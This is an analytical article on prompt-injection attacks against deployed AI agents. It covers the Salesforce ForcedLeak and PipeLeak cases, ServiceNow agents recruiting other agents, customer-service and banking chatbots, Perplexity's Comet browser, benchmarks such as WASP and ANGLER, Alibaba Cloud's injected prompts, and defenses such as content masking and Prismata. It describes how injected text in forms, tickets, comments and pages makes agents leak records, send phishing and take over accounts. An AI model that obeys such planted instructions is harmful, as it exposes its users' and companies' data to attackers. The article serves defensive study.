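Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and leads (potential customers), and its Agentforce product is for building agents that work with those records. In July 2025 the research group Noma Labs found that an outsider could obtain data about a company's leads by filling in a web form. It named the attack ForcedLeak and described it in a report that Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*.

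This version of the attack required the company to use Agentforce and to have switched on Web-to-Lead, as Noma did for its test. Web-to-Lead creates a form that adds whatever people enter to the company's Salesforce records. A company that turns it on normally wants as many strangers as possible to fill in the form. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example. An attacker can check whether a company uses the feature by looking for the form.

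Most of the form's fields were too short for an elaborate instruction. The name, company and email fields each accepted between 40 and 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000, so Noma put its instructions there. It wrote them as a numbered list of questions that a prospective customer might send. One asked for the email addresses of the company's other leads.

The text then stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent about that lead. In Noma's test, the employee told the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email to them with the results. This wording helped the attacker a great deal, because the employee had asked the agent to act on the stranger's text. By Wang and colleagues' test, a lead is a participant who may ask questions but has no authority over other people's records, and the agent failed to enforce that limit. Noma considers the request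 realistic, which is plausible for a sales team whose job is to answer enquiries. But Noma refined the wording to reach this version, and the demonstration doesn't show that a vaguer request, such as one for a summary of the week's leads, would have worked too.

Noma extracted the addresses with the same method as EchoLeak, an image whose URL contained the stolen data. A content security policy again restricted which sites the browser could load images from, but one of the domains on Salesforce's list of allowed sites had expired, and anyone could buy it. Noma bought it for $5 and set up a server there to record incoming requests. When the agent's answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the addresses to Noma's server.

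Noma calls this step essential because without it the model would have followed the instructions but no data would have left. The purchase cheaply gave the attacker control of a site that Salesforce trusted. It also depended on luck, since only one person can own a domain, and this one was available only because Salesforce had let it lapse and left it on the list. An attacker with the same form and the same employee, but no expired domain, would have needed another way to get the data out.

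Noma demonstrated the theft of leads' email addresses. Its report also lists sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history as data at risk, though this would depend on what each company let its agent read. Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on July 28 and published it on September 25. By then Salesforce had bought back the domain and released patches that keep agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, as its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* confirms. These repairs blocked the route for sending data out, but outsiders could still fill in the form and an agent would still read what they wrote.

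### The same form with a different outlet

In April 2026 the security company Capsule Security published an attack called PipeLeak, which again began with a public lead form in Agentforce. The form accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). An employee later asked the agent to review the lead. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the agent then retrieved lead records and emailed them out. Capsule showed that one form submission could extract records in bulk.

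PipeLeak required less of the attacker than ForcedLeak did, because the attacker needed an email address instead of the expired domain. But it worked only if the company had let its agent send email without approval. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have a person confirm such actions. Capsule replied that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Claw Times reports that Salesforce then fixed the particular scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for emails that agents send.

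Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Text in the comments field of a SharePoint form led an agent to collect customers' names, addresses and phone numbers and email them to the attacker. Microsoft's safety software flagged the behavior as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, though according to Claw Times the patch didn't fully prevent data leaks.

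### An employee's ticket and an administrator's agent

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run internal services such as the IT help desk, and its AI agents are called Now Assist. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that an employee with very few privileges could use a ticket to direct an administrator's agents (The Hacker News, November 2025). The attacker needs an account inside the company, which is more access than an anonymous outsider has but less than a developer with a database key. At many companies, every employee has an account that can file tickets.

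Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He also set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorted and summarized tickets, and the other could read, create and change records in a range of tables. The low-ranking user then filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy in the text of another ticket, which the user wasn't allowed to open. The user also instructed the agent to find another agent that could do this if it couldn't do it alone.

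The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket. That agent had no tool for changing records, but Now Assist includes a component that looks for a suitable agent when another can't finish a task. It found the second agent, which copied the confidential text into the low-ranking user's ticket, where the user could read it. As in the Supabase demonstration, the attacker used the same ticket to deliver the instructions and receive the data. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

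Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the conversation, so what an attacker can do depends on who asks about the ticket. If a colleague with equally few rights had asked, the copy would have failed because that colleague couldn't open the confidential ticket either. When an administrator asked, Costello could do much more. In other tests, he got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role, which gave that user permanent control after an agent read a single ticket. Where the system could send mail, he also had agents email the contents of records to an outside address. An attacker who can't choose who asks about the ticket may have to wait for an administrator to do so, although help-desk tickets tend to reach people with high privileges.

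Some of the other preconditions were ServiceNow's defaults. The software puts agents published to the same channel on one team and lets them find each other, often without the administrator realizing it. But the attack also required the agents' tools to run without supervision. If the powerful agent had been in supervised mode, the administrator would have seen the proposed change and could have refused it. AppOmni recommends supervision for any tool that changes records or sends email, and separate teams for weak and powerful agents. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but customers can follow both recommendations for free by changing their settings.

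ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Like Supabase's response, this is defensible because each component did what its permissions allowed. But with no patch to wait for, customers remain exposed if they keep the default grouping and let tools run unsupervised.

AppOmni later reported a different ServiceNow flaw that didn't require the attacker to plant text for someone else's agent to read. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* explains that an attacker could impersonate an administrator and direct a built-in agent to create a new account with full access, without a real administrator opening a ticket. The flaw was in how the system verified identity, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would have obeyed, because the orders appeared to come from an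 administrator.

### Attacks on working customer-service agents in 2026

Researchers ran most of these attacks on systems they had set up themselves. In 2025, for example, Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent and connected it to a Salesforce test database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the replica gave out complete customer records and that Microsoft later confirmed the injection no longer worked. Such replicas show that an attack is possible, but only under settings the researchers chose.

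In 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire tested companies' own customer-service chatbots for security flaws. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reporting such flaws. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in these payments over a few weekends, without automated scanning tools. The payments show that companies accepted his findings as real flaws in their products, but the total doesn't show how many chatbots he failed to exploit.

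One of De Ceukelaire's methods used a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. He forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot took him for a customer. He then typed an instruction into the chat, and the chatbot wrote a phishing message and sent it to somebody else from the company's own support address. This was direct injection, so he didn't have to wait for an employee to read anything, and he needed no access to a private database. The recipient still had to fall for the message, but would have had much less reason to doubt it than one from a stranger. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents*, based on his DEF CON 34 talk, also covers ways around multi-factor authentication and the theft of one-time codes for other accounts.

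Banks let the sender of a transfer add a short description, which the recipient's bank displays. This input is harder to block than a form. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the Dutch bank bunq's assistant by putting instructions in the description of a €0.02 transfer. When the recipient asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, it read the description and delivered a personalized phishing message inside the bank's app.

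The attacker needed two cents, a bank account to send them from, and the victim's account details. The last two make this attacker easier to trace than someone who fills in an anonymous web form. Even without the assistant, the sender could have written a lie in the payment description, but the customer would have seen it as a stranger's note beside a tiny payment, whereas the assistant presented it as advice from the bank.

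## Posts and comments on websites the attacker does not own

To post a comment on a public website, an attacker needs at most an account there, which is usually free. The comment can reach anyone who visits the page, whereas a support form delivers text to only one company. An agent browsing for a visitor reads the comment with the rest of the page. The agent often works inside the visitor's logged-in accounts, so an attacker who misdirects it can act with the visitor's permissions.

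Attackers already plant injections this way. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 38,675 attacked web pages, about five in six of them built around injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The injection was in a block of user-generated content on 9,960 of the pages, more than in any other location except ordinary paragraphs. The collection doesn't measure how common such attacks are across the web, because it started from pages that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious.

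### A test that limits the attacker to posting

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) argues that earlier tests of web agents gave attackers too much access. Some let the attacker control the whole page, but someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. Others placed pop-ups or colored text over pages that the attacker could not plausibly alter. The paper also objects to tests with harmless goals, such as making an agent print a taunt, because an agent that does so might still fail at a damaging task with several steps.

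The WASP benchmark tests agents on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker can post on Reddit, open an issue on GitLab (a bug report or change request), and comment on either site, but can't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit anyone else's words. The attacker also has only black-box access to the agent.

Of the 21 attacker goals, 12 are on GitLab and include deleting the user's project, making the attacker a co-owner of it and stealing an access token. The other nine are on Reddit and include changing the email address on the user's account, sending a scam message and posting insults. Most of these goals require the user's permissions. A stranger could post the insults without an agent, but not under the user's name.

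Each site also has two harmless user requests, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue or commenting on a post. Pairing every goal with both requests gives 42 scenarios, and the team ran each with two kinds of injection, for 84 tests per agent. The post contained either the whole instruction or a link with the instruction in its address, where agents with no memory of earlier pages could still see it.

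Evtimov and colleagues measured how often agents began the attacker's task and how often they finished it. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether it had begun the task, and a program checked the final state of the site to determine whether it had finished. In the main experiment, the attacker knew what the user would ask and presented the malicious step as necessary for that request. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents began the attacker's task in 16 to 86% of tests and finished it in 0 to 17%.

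| Model | Began the attacker's task | Finished it | Ordinary tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% | 4% | Not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1% | 14% |

Every agent in the table had some defense. OpenAI had trained o1 to give text from tools less weight than the user's words, but attackers diverted it most often. The other four agents had a warning in their instructions, which worked better. Without the warning, the GPT-4o agent began the attacker's task in 43% of tests.

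The low finishing rates had more to do with the agents' lack of skill, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". They labeled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one of the user requests and found that its first action served the attacker in nearly half the cases. It sometimes returned to the user's request, but it often got lost, clicking on irrelevant parts of the page while still pursuing the attack in its written reasoning. The most capable agent, o1, finished about one attack for every five it began, while the others finished between one in 14 and one in 21. The agents also did poorly on legitimate tasks, as the last column shows, although those tasks were harder than the requests in the attack tests.

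If the agents' incompetence was the main protection, the 2025 figures would soon be out of date, because a more capable agent that was just as easy to divert would complete more attacks.

The team also tested an attacker who didn't know the user's request and could refer only to "your task". GPT-4o then began the attacker's task in 7% of tests, compared with 23% when the attacker knew the request, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 32%, compared with 50%. In each set of 84 tests, the agent finished the attacker's task zero to three times, which is too few for a useful comparison. On many pages, an attacker can easily guess the request. For example, people who open a bug report usually want to read, answer or close it.

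WASP starts each agent on the page with the attacker's post, so it doesn't measure how likely a useful victim is to visit that page. A project's owner is likely to read a new issue, and in some projects a new issue triggers an automated job that reads it immediately. A comment far down a long Reddit thread reaches an agent only when someone uses one there.

### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

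*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarizing the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from human readers until they click on it. Comet gave the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. With no further action from the user, the agent followed the instructions in the comment. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, copied the email address, and had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address. It then read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and code as a reply to the attacker's comment. The attacker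 could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

The attacker needed a Reddit account and some knowledge of how Perplexity's login worked. The victim had to use Comet, be logged in to the right accounts, and ask for a summary of the page with the attacker's comment. The attacker also had to be watching the thread, since login codes usually expire within minutes and anyone else reading it could have used the code first. These conditions make the attack a poor way to target a specific person, but a comment in a popular thread could reach any Comet user who visited it.

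Browsers prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, so someone who posts a Reddit comment normally can't use it to read a reader's Gmail. Comet's agent could open both sites as the user, so this protection didn't stop the attack. As in the Supabase demonstration, the attacker used one public text box both to deliver instructions and to receive data.

A few months earlier, the agents tested in WASP had often failed to complete attacks that took a handful of steps on one site, whereas Comet completed a longer chain across three sites. Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate, so their demonstration can't be compared with WASP's 17%, but at least one product on sale in 2025 could evidently complete such an attack.

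Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was gone, but after publishing its findings on August 20, Brave found that Comet was still partly vulnerable to this kind of attack. That October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported another injection flaw in Comet and one in Fellou, another AI browser.

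### Newer models and stronger attackers

Researchers still use WASP, as in *Heads of Security* (2026), but its original attacks are much less effective against recent models. In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) ran 42 of them on an agent using GPT-5.4-mini. Only one succeeded, getting the agent to change the email address on the user's Reddit account. The other 41 didn't divert the agent at all, so the agent's incompetence at carrying out the attacks can't explain why they failed.

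This is partly because the attacks were crude. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that WASP's planted GitLab issues were titled "A note from a gentleman thief", and that an agent could carry out the user's request without reading the issue's description. They gave the issues believable titles, changed the request so that the agent had to read the description, and had a language model rewrite attacks that failed. The strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They consider this a minimum, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

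*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for models from 2026. It tested agents on existing simulations of nine websites, including Facebook, GitHub and YouTube, using a program that revises its attacks based on the results of earlier ones. One of the program's five attack types puts the injection in ordinary page content, such as a community post or discussion note, so the results for that type are close to what a commenter could achieve.

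| Model | Year | Clicked the planted link | Finished the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 29% | 10% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2025 | 69% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 2026 | 63% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 2026 | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | 0% | 0% |

The strongest models in the table almost never obeyed a planted post, although they are far more skillful than WASP's agents. Their resistance improved along with their skill, a possibility that WASP's reasoning did not rule out. However, GLM-5V-Turbo, also released in 2026, completed nearly a third of the attacks, so a recent model is not necessarily resistant.

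The overall averages from this test are a misleading estimate of the risk from comments. The average attack success rate against GPT-6.1 Sol is 9.7%, but nearly all of that comes from attacks that add text to the user's own request, which someone who can only post comments cannot do. Those attacks succeeded 33% of the time.

GPT-4o finished at most 4% of attacks in WASP's main experiment but 39% in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues gave their attacker easier goals, a third of which involved only browsing, such as leading the agent to a certain page. Their attacker could also place a second injection on the linked page. WASP's low finishing rates therefore depended on the difficulty of the attacks as well as the skill of the agents.

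Attackers also succeed more often when they can revise an injection after it fails. Chen and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from their collection and had language models rewrite each injection after every failure, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4% of tasks. With rewriting, the attacker succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% against GPT-5.5. Many of those successes only changed the agent's answer. Where the attack had to change something else, such as a file or message, the rates were 8% and 29%.

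These rates cover injections in every part of a page, and the rewriting models could move the text as well as reword it, whereas a commenter mostly can't move it. A task also counts as a success for the attacker if any of the 64 attempts worked, while Huang and colleagues count each attempt separately. Even so, as in the email contest, single-attempt results are a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

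### Defenses that separate the site's words from its users' words

After the Comet attack, Chaikin and Sahib advised browser makers to treat everything on a page as untrusted. Two defenses from July 2026 instead divide each page much as WASP does. They treat what the site's owner wrote, such as menus and buttons, as trusted, and what users and other outsiders contributed as untrusted.

Untrusted Content Masking, the proposal from Nikolić and colleagues, replaces each piece of untrusted content with a labeled blank before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information from a hidden comment, it queries a second model, which reads the comment but can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a short list. Such an answer can't carry an injected instruction. When a task requires the comment's actual words, the user must approve them first.

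None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against this defense, compared with 17% without it and 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions. The agent still completed all the users' requests. In separate tests on ten websites the team built, masking raised the cost of a typical task by 5% to 84%.

A comment can still make the second model give a false answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a certain code project. Because the project names are hidden from the agent, it asks the second model about each project until it gets a yes. If the list includes an attacker's project whose name makes the second model answer yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. The attacker would have to guess the user's task, and could steer the agent's choice but not give it a new task.

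Villa and Tan's defense, Prismata, restricts what the agent can do as well as what it reads. In their main example, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a product review tells the agent to reset the user's password. For every button and form field, a model judges whether the user's request requires it. The model is given only the request and the nested page elements that contain that button or field. The review is elsewhere on the page, so it can't influence the decision about the account settings button, which Prismata disables.

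A second check works down from the top of the page and labels each region by its likely author before examining its contents. A heading such as "Reviews" is enough to mark everything below it as user content. Prismata then removes that content, or lets the agent read it but not click on anything in it. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so the agent can't override them even if an injection fools it.

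The method could fail where a button sits inside user content and nothing on the page marks that content as a user's. Villa and Tan looked for such cases on 5,664 pages. Of about 90,000 pieces of outside content, 1.2% contained something to click or fill in, and only 94 pieces (0.1%) also lacked such a mark. Language models labeled the content, so these figures depend on how accurately they did so.

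There is little published evidence on comments. Prismata, a defense, cut the average success rate of attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%, but those attacks used pop-ups. In its tests with posts and comments, only one WASP attack succeeded without the defense, and Prismata prevented it. Prismata also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 29.9% to 26.6%. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in images, or attacks that stay within the user's request, such as a fake review that persuades an agent shopping for a bow tie to buy a worse one.

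Neither team tested its defense on the Comet attack. Prismata would probably have blocked the final reply, because summarizing a page doesn't require posting on it. Masking would have hidden the malicious comment, but a Reddit thread is mostly text written by strangers, so the user would have had to approve that text before the agent could summarize it. A user who wanted a summary to avoid reading the thread may not check the text carefully.

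Both defenses assume that the site's owner is honest, so neither protects users if the owner plants the injection. Nikolić and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organizations. They suggest applying the defense to a list of approved sites and using weaker protections elsewhere.

An honest site owner can also fail to mark some untrusted content. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left only the issue description containing the injection unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded. They found that 15 to 30 rules were enough to mark all the untrusted parts of a large site. For owners who don't write such rules, a language model can infer them from the page's structure. In a trial, it found every kind of untrusted content on Reddit but missed about 7% of the kinds on Booking.com and 10% of those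 on GitLab.

Wikis are hard to place in this division. On an open wiki, an outsider can rewrite the article itself, which is more control than the attacker has in WASP, and the new text looks the same as the rest of the page. Other editors may undo the change, but an agent could read the page first. Nikolić and colleagues included a wiki among their ten websites and treated its articles as untrusted, but planted no attacks there. With the article masked, an agent could count the steps in a procedure for chemical spills but would need the user's approval to read them out. Prismata would need some sign in the page's structure that users wrote the article, which a wiki that resembles an ordinary reference site may lack.

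## Websites and services run by the attacker

A website's owner controls everything the site sends to a visitor's browser, including the layout, the images, the scripts (programs that run in the browser) and any text hidden from human readers. A company that runs an online service for other programs likewise controls every response it sends them. Someone who can only post comments on a site controls far less. But an owner can often harm visitors without prompt injection, so it is less obvious what the attacker gains by targeting a visitor's agent.

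### Owners and malicious users

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers of web agents into website owners and malicious users. An owner can change anything on the page, while a malicious user can only add what the site accepts from its users, such as a product photo or a comment. The paper counts someone who breaks into a site as its owner, because the intruder gains the same control. For estimating risk, however, owners and intruders are very different, because anyone can set up a new site but few people can break into a well-known one.

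The team sorts six published attacks this way:

| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker changes | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Malicious user | Posts and comments | Black-box |
| VWA-Adv | Malicious user | A product photo, so that captioning software misdescribes it to the agent | Black-box or white-box |
| VPI | Malicious user | Pop-ups, emails and messages | Black-box |
| Pop-up | Website owner | Pop-ups | Black-box |
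| EIA | Website owner | A nearly transparent page element that collects personal details | Black-box |
| WebInject | Website owner | The colors of the page's pixels | White-box |

Liu and colleagues list VPI's attacker as a malicious user in one place and as a website owner in another. Both labels are partly right, because VPI combines attacks with quite different preconditions. Anyone can send an email, but normally only the website's owner can add a pop-up.

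An attacker who owns the website or service can also hide an attack more easily. When Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors, some were fairly accurate against written instructions and visible changes to images, but they largely failed against attacks that used neither. A malicious user can sometimes carry out such an attack too, as the altered photos in VWA-Adv show, but an owner has more ways to do it.

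A site's owner can also build a setting in which a harmful instruction seems appropriate. Harper (2026), in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*, reports that researchers tricked agents with games that the agents could win only by breaking their own safety rules.

### WebInject

Many web agents choose actions, such as clicking at a certain point, based on a screenshot of the page. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, called WebInject in later papers, that makes the agent click where the attacker chooses. The attack changes the colors of the page's pixels too slightly for a person to be likely to notice, and it adds no words to the page.

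The attacker uses a copy of the agent's model to calculate how changing each pixel affects the probability of the chosen click. A program then adjusts the pixels in many small steps to raise that probability. The calculation requires the model's internal parameters, which makes the attack white-box. Each type of monitor shifts colors differently, and the agent's screenshot includes the shift. Earlier attacks ignored this shift, and their pixel patterns never worked when the team put them in a page. The team therefore trained a separate neural network to predict the shift and allowed for it in the calculation.

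The attacker must also guess roughly what the user will ask and which kind of monitor they have. In tests on 212 real and 500 generated web pages, the attack made five small, openly available models produce the exact click 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 3 to 35% for pop-ups with written instructions. Rewording the user's request made little difference. The team didn't test closed models, whose parameters outsiders can't obtain, and acknowledges that an attacker may be unable to alter a highly trusted site such as Amazon.

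These rates are for a single click, and its value to the page's owner depends on what the owner could have done without it. Wang and colleagues mention sending the user to a malicious page, starting a malware download, and click fraud, which means faking clicks on advertisements to collect money. A page's own script can already do the first two, so the agent adds little there. The agent is more useful for click fraud, because advertisements often sit in a frame supplied by another company's server. Browsers prevent the page's script from clicking inside that frame, but an agent can click there as a person would.

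### Whether the attacker needs the agent

The added-power test is whether the attacker could have reached the same goal with the access the attack already requires. Evtimov and colleagues used it to object to tests that let the attacker control a shop's checkout form.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), which presents a defense for browser agents, uses the same test to decide which attacks to consider. It includes only attacks that the attacker can't carry out with their own scripts or content. It assumes that the site's owner is honest and excludes attackers who control the site.

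That leaves outside companies whose material appears on the owner's page, such as advertisers and payment services. Iqbal cites a finding that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. Some supply a script that runs with the page's full authority, so they have much of an owner's power and little need for an agent. Others are confined to a frame and would need the agent's help to reach the rest of the page.

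These companies also weaken defenses that treat a site's own text as more trustworthy than its users' comments. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard records listed the site itself as the source of 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or changed. A defense that relies on those records would treat an advertiser's text as the site's own.

Whether an owner needs the agent depends on the goal:

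| What the owner wants | Without an agent | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| A card number entered at the owner's checkout | The owner receives it | Nothing |
| A click on another company's advertisement | The browser blocks the page's script | A click that resembles the user's own |
| A purchase at a fake shop | The owner must fool a person | A buyer that may not notice the fake |
| Messages in the user's mailbox | The browser keeps other sites out | Access, if the agent can open the mailbox |
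| Files on the user's computer | The browser keeps websites out | Access, if the agent can read files |

The fake shop is a borderline case. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers sent the Comet browser to an imitation Walmart site to buy an Apple Watch. Comet sometimes entered the user's stored address and card details and finished the order in seconds without asking for confirmation. Fake shops cheated people long before agents existed, so the attacker gained no new kind of power. But a person might have noticed an odd web address or a poor imitation, and an agent that misses such signs would raise the share of visitors who lose money.

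The argument from the checkout form doesn't extend to mail and files, because owning a shop's page gives no access to its visitors' email. If an agent can open both the page and the visitor's email, the owner's instructions on the page can lead it into the email, much as a Reddit comment led Comet into a user's Gmail. Iqbal's exclusion of owners is reasonable for a defense that covers one page at a time, since an owner rarely needs help on their own page. But a general estimate of risk that excluded owners would miss the attacks from which they gain most.

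The Reddit comment also shows that an attacker doesn't really need to own a website to steal emails. A website's owner has more ways to present the instructions, but someone with a free account may be able to steal the same emails.

### Getting the agent to visit

Almost anyone can own a website, but getting the agent of a victim worth attacking to open it is much harder. The attacker can email a link, post one on a popular site, or try to get the website into search results. Search results may matter more for agents than for people, because an agent doing research often chooses which pages to open, and its user may never see the names of those pages.

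WebInject is harder to trigger, because the user's request must be close to one that the attacker prepared for. An attack that only tells the agent to open the user's mailbox would depend less on the request, but the agent would need access to the mailbox.

Few website owners seem to attempt prompt injection, at least in the places that one security company searched. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217 million web responses collected by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Headers are lines that a server sends with a page, and browsers don't normally display them. The scan found 7,959 sites whose headers contained text aimed at AI agents, and 30 injection attempts among them. A related scan of llms.txt, a file in which a site can address language models, found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites. Signals Corps, which published both scans, sells protection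 for agents, so it had no obvious reason to report low numbers.

The scans probably miss many injections, since attackers more often put them in a page's ordinary text. If a site owner's server recognizes an agent, it can also send the injection only to the agent and a normal page to everyone else, including the crawlers that build public archives.

### Whether companies attack their own users

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safer design for web agents and treats website owners and model providers as trusted, on the grounds that these companies have little incentive to attack their own users and damage their reputations. This is plausible for a large shop with regular customers, but it doesn't apply to someone who registers a domain for a week. The risk to a company's reputation also deters it only if users are likely to find out and the company regards what it is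 doing as an attack.

Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, tested this reasoning in December 2026. A developer had been using an AI agent to check on storage, databases and bills through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries returned 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. As The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes, the text told the agent to send back:

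- the computer's login name and the email address in the developer's Git settings (Git is a program that tracks changes to code)
- the computer's public internet address and details of any cloud service it ran on
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

The queries did not require any of the information the injected text asked for. According to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the text threatened to reject the agent and promised to unlock further requests if it complied. The developer did not send the information, and nobody has produced evidence that any agent sent it.

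The developer repeated the queries with a separate program and found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. This makes it unlikely that an outsider had tampered with the traffic. The text appeared only when a request included the exact string that identifies the official tool, and KIberblick adds that it appeared even without an access key. These checks were run on one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

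On December 2, the company confirmed that it had sent the text. It said a high rate of calls from an AI agent had triggered an abuse defense, which requested information about the agent's surroundings to distinguish suspicious automation from normal use. It promised to use the information only for security, to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. The company has not explained why a single request was enough to trigger the text, although The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have contributed. KIberblick found no confirmation that the promised change was in place.

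James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's queries began to fail. Another organization's website had returned it to his AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed a connection to the Alibaba Cloud case.

Alibaba Cloud already had almost everything the attack needed. It wrote its own responses, and a customer's routine query triggered the attack. The data would have gone to an address on the same domain, so a rule that let the agent contact only Alibaba Cloud would not have stopped it. The company could already see where each request came from and what the customer stored on its servers, but not the Git email address, the repository or the agent's instructions. An agent that complied would have sent these from the customer's own computer, so the attack passes the added-power test even though the provider was already a trusted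 partner.

The case shows that a company with a reputation to lose may inject prompts into its customers' agents when it considers the purpose legitimate, though it doesn't suggest that large companies will start stealing card numbers. Publicity apparently led the company to back down within days, which supports part of Piet and colleagues' reasoning. But the risk to its reputation had an effect only after the injection, and only because a developer noticed the text. An unsupervised agent might have complied without anyone reading the exchange.

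### Steering the agent toward a sale

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to influence their customers' agents. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* tests how well a provider could do this by writing only the content attached to its own product. The provider may own a website, but a listing on someone else's marketplace might be enough. The provider can't change the facts about the product, see the user's private information or give the agent new permissions.

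The provider's text contained general instructions to keep its product at the center of the comparison, connect the product to any information the agent had about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent supplied the personal details. For example, a hotel doesn't know that a particular traveler sleeps badly, but the traveler's assistant might have that information and could mention it when recommending the hotel's quiet rooms.

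In the main experiment, GPT-5 served as the assistant and six language models took turns playing the user. Each task offered three options, and the provider's option always met the user's basic requirements, though it was sometimes worse or more expensive than the others. The team ran 144 versions of the tasks for each simulated user, in three existing test environments for assistants that make suggestions unprompted. It then compared how often the user chose the provider's option with neutral text and with the injection:

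| Environment | Neutral text | With the injection | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The injection raised the rate in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. Personal details accounted for much of the effect. With GPT-5 as the user, adding the instruction about private information raised the rate in PARE by 36 points over only telling the agent to favor the product. The same instruction added just 5 points in ProPerSim, probably because the assistant there already drew on the user's history. Part of the gain in PARE may therefore come from comparing a personalized recommendation with a generic one, and an assistant that personalized every option might be harder to steer.

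In a replay of 43 recommendations from PARE, the simulated users accepted 91% of those that correctly matched the product to their needs and rejected every one that described the wrong configuration, even when it was much longer. They also chose the provider's option less often when it was visibly worse.

A smaller experiment allowed up to five exchanges about commitments such as attending an event or taking on an unpaid responsibility. The assistant supported the provider's goal in 23 of 25 tasks with the injection, compared with 8 without it. Users gave full approval in 6 tasks with the injection and 2 without it. The injection clearly changed the assistant's behavior, but a difference of four tasks is weak evidence that it affected users' final decisions. All the users were language models, so these rates don't predict how often people would agree.

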